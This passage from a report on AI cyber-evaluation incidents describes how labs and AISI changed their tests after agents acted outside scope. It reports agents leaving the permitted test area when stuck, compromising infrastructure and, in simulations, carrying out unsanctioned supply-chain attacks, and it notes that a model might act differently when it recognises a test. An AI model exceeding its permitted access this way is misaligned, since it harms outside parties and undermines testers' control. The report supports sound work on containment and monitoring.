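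Monitoring that blocks only actions outside the test is more promising, because it protects outsiders without reducing the ability the tester wants to measure. Ordinary safeguards may protect outsiders but also reduce that ability. OpenAI found that using ChatGPT's normal harness and instructions reduced a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym more than 100-fold, but a model under those conditions might also refuse parts of the test.

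### Changes to the tests and the work that remains

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests after the incident. On 1 October, AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced that it had made three changes and could resume most testing:

- **Internet access:** AISI has tightened its controls. Its August report had promised that staff would have to justify access for each test instead of granting it by default.
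- **Monitoring:** AISI now monitors tests as they run. It had promised a system that could flag or block actions outside the scope.
- **Test design:** AISI has reassessed how it designs tests and their environments. The August plan was to assume that a capable model may exceed its instructions, limit in advance what it could do, and check that each task is solvable by the intended route.

AISI calls this a first phase, and some testing had still not resumed. In August, it was also checking past tests for similar behaviour and arranging a review by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models.

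The requirement that tasks be solvable will be difficult to apply to the hardest tests. Before the Hugging Face incident, 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another came from those 198. Agents seem more likely to leave the permitted area when they are stuck. But unsolved tasks are the ones that can show whether a new model is better than the last. FrontierCyber and Zero Energy have no planned solution, so tests like these need the strongest containment.

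Testers also can't count on newer models to behave better. AISI reported on 28 September that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned software supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Simulations let testers study this behaviour without involving real people, although a model might act differently if it recognised the simulation.

*Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (Siddik, 2026) proposes a protocol for the whole process. Testers write down the goal and scope, list every tool, login and outward connection, and test those connections before the run. They keep network records and transcripts, and decide in advance who can pause the test and who must notify others. Testing the connections should have revealed the open connection in Irregular's environment. It probably wouldn't have revealed the previously unknown weaknesses that OpenAI's agents found, so monitoring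 is still necessary.

OpenAI now requires monitoring of written reasoning in every test where a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is false, they should pause the activity. The company also planned to review how it and outside testers agree on internet access, reduced safeguards and stopping conditions. Irregular is preparing a white paper on running cyber tests securely, according to its *Addressing Recent Incidents*.

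### Government responses

The US and British governments have so far responded with voluntary measures. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* that the White House completed a voluntary framework for testing advanced American models in early August. If the framework leads to more tests of hacking ability, good containment will matter more.

*Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's NCSC, called for real-time oversight and warned that detecting an incident afterwards would not be enough. AISI plans to develop good practice with AI companies, which could later inform formal technical standards, but it is not seeking to impose requirements on developers (*Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, 2026). Neither government's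 plan would therefore require a company to disclose a leak, and Google's two-month silence suggests that some won't do so promptly by choice.
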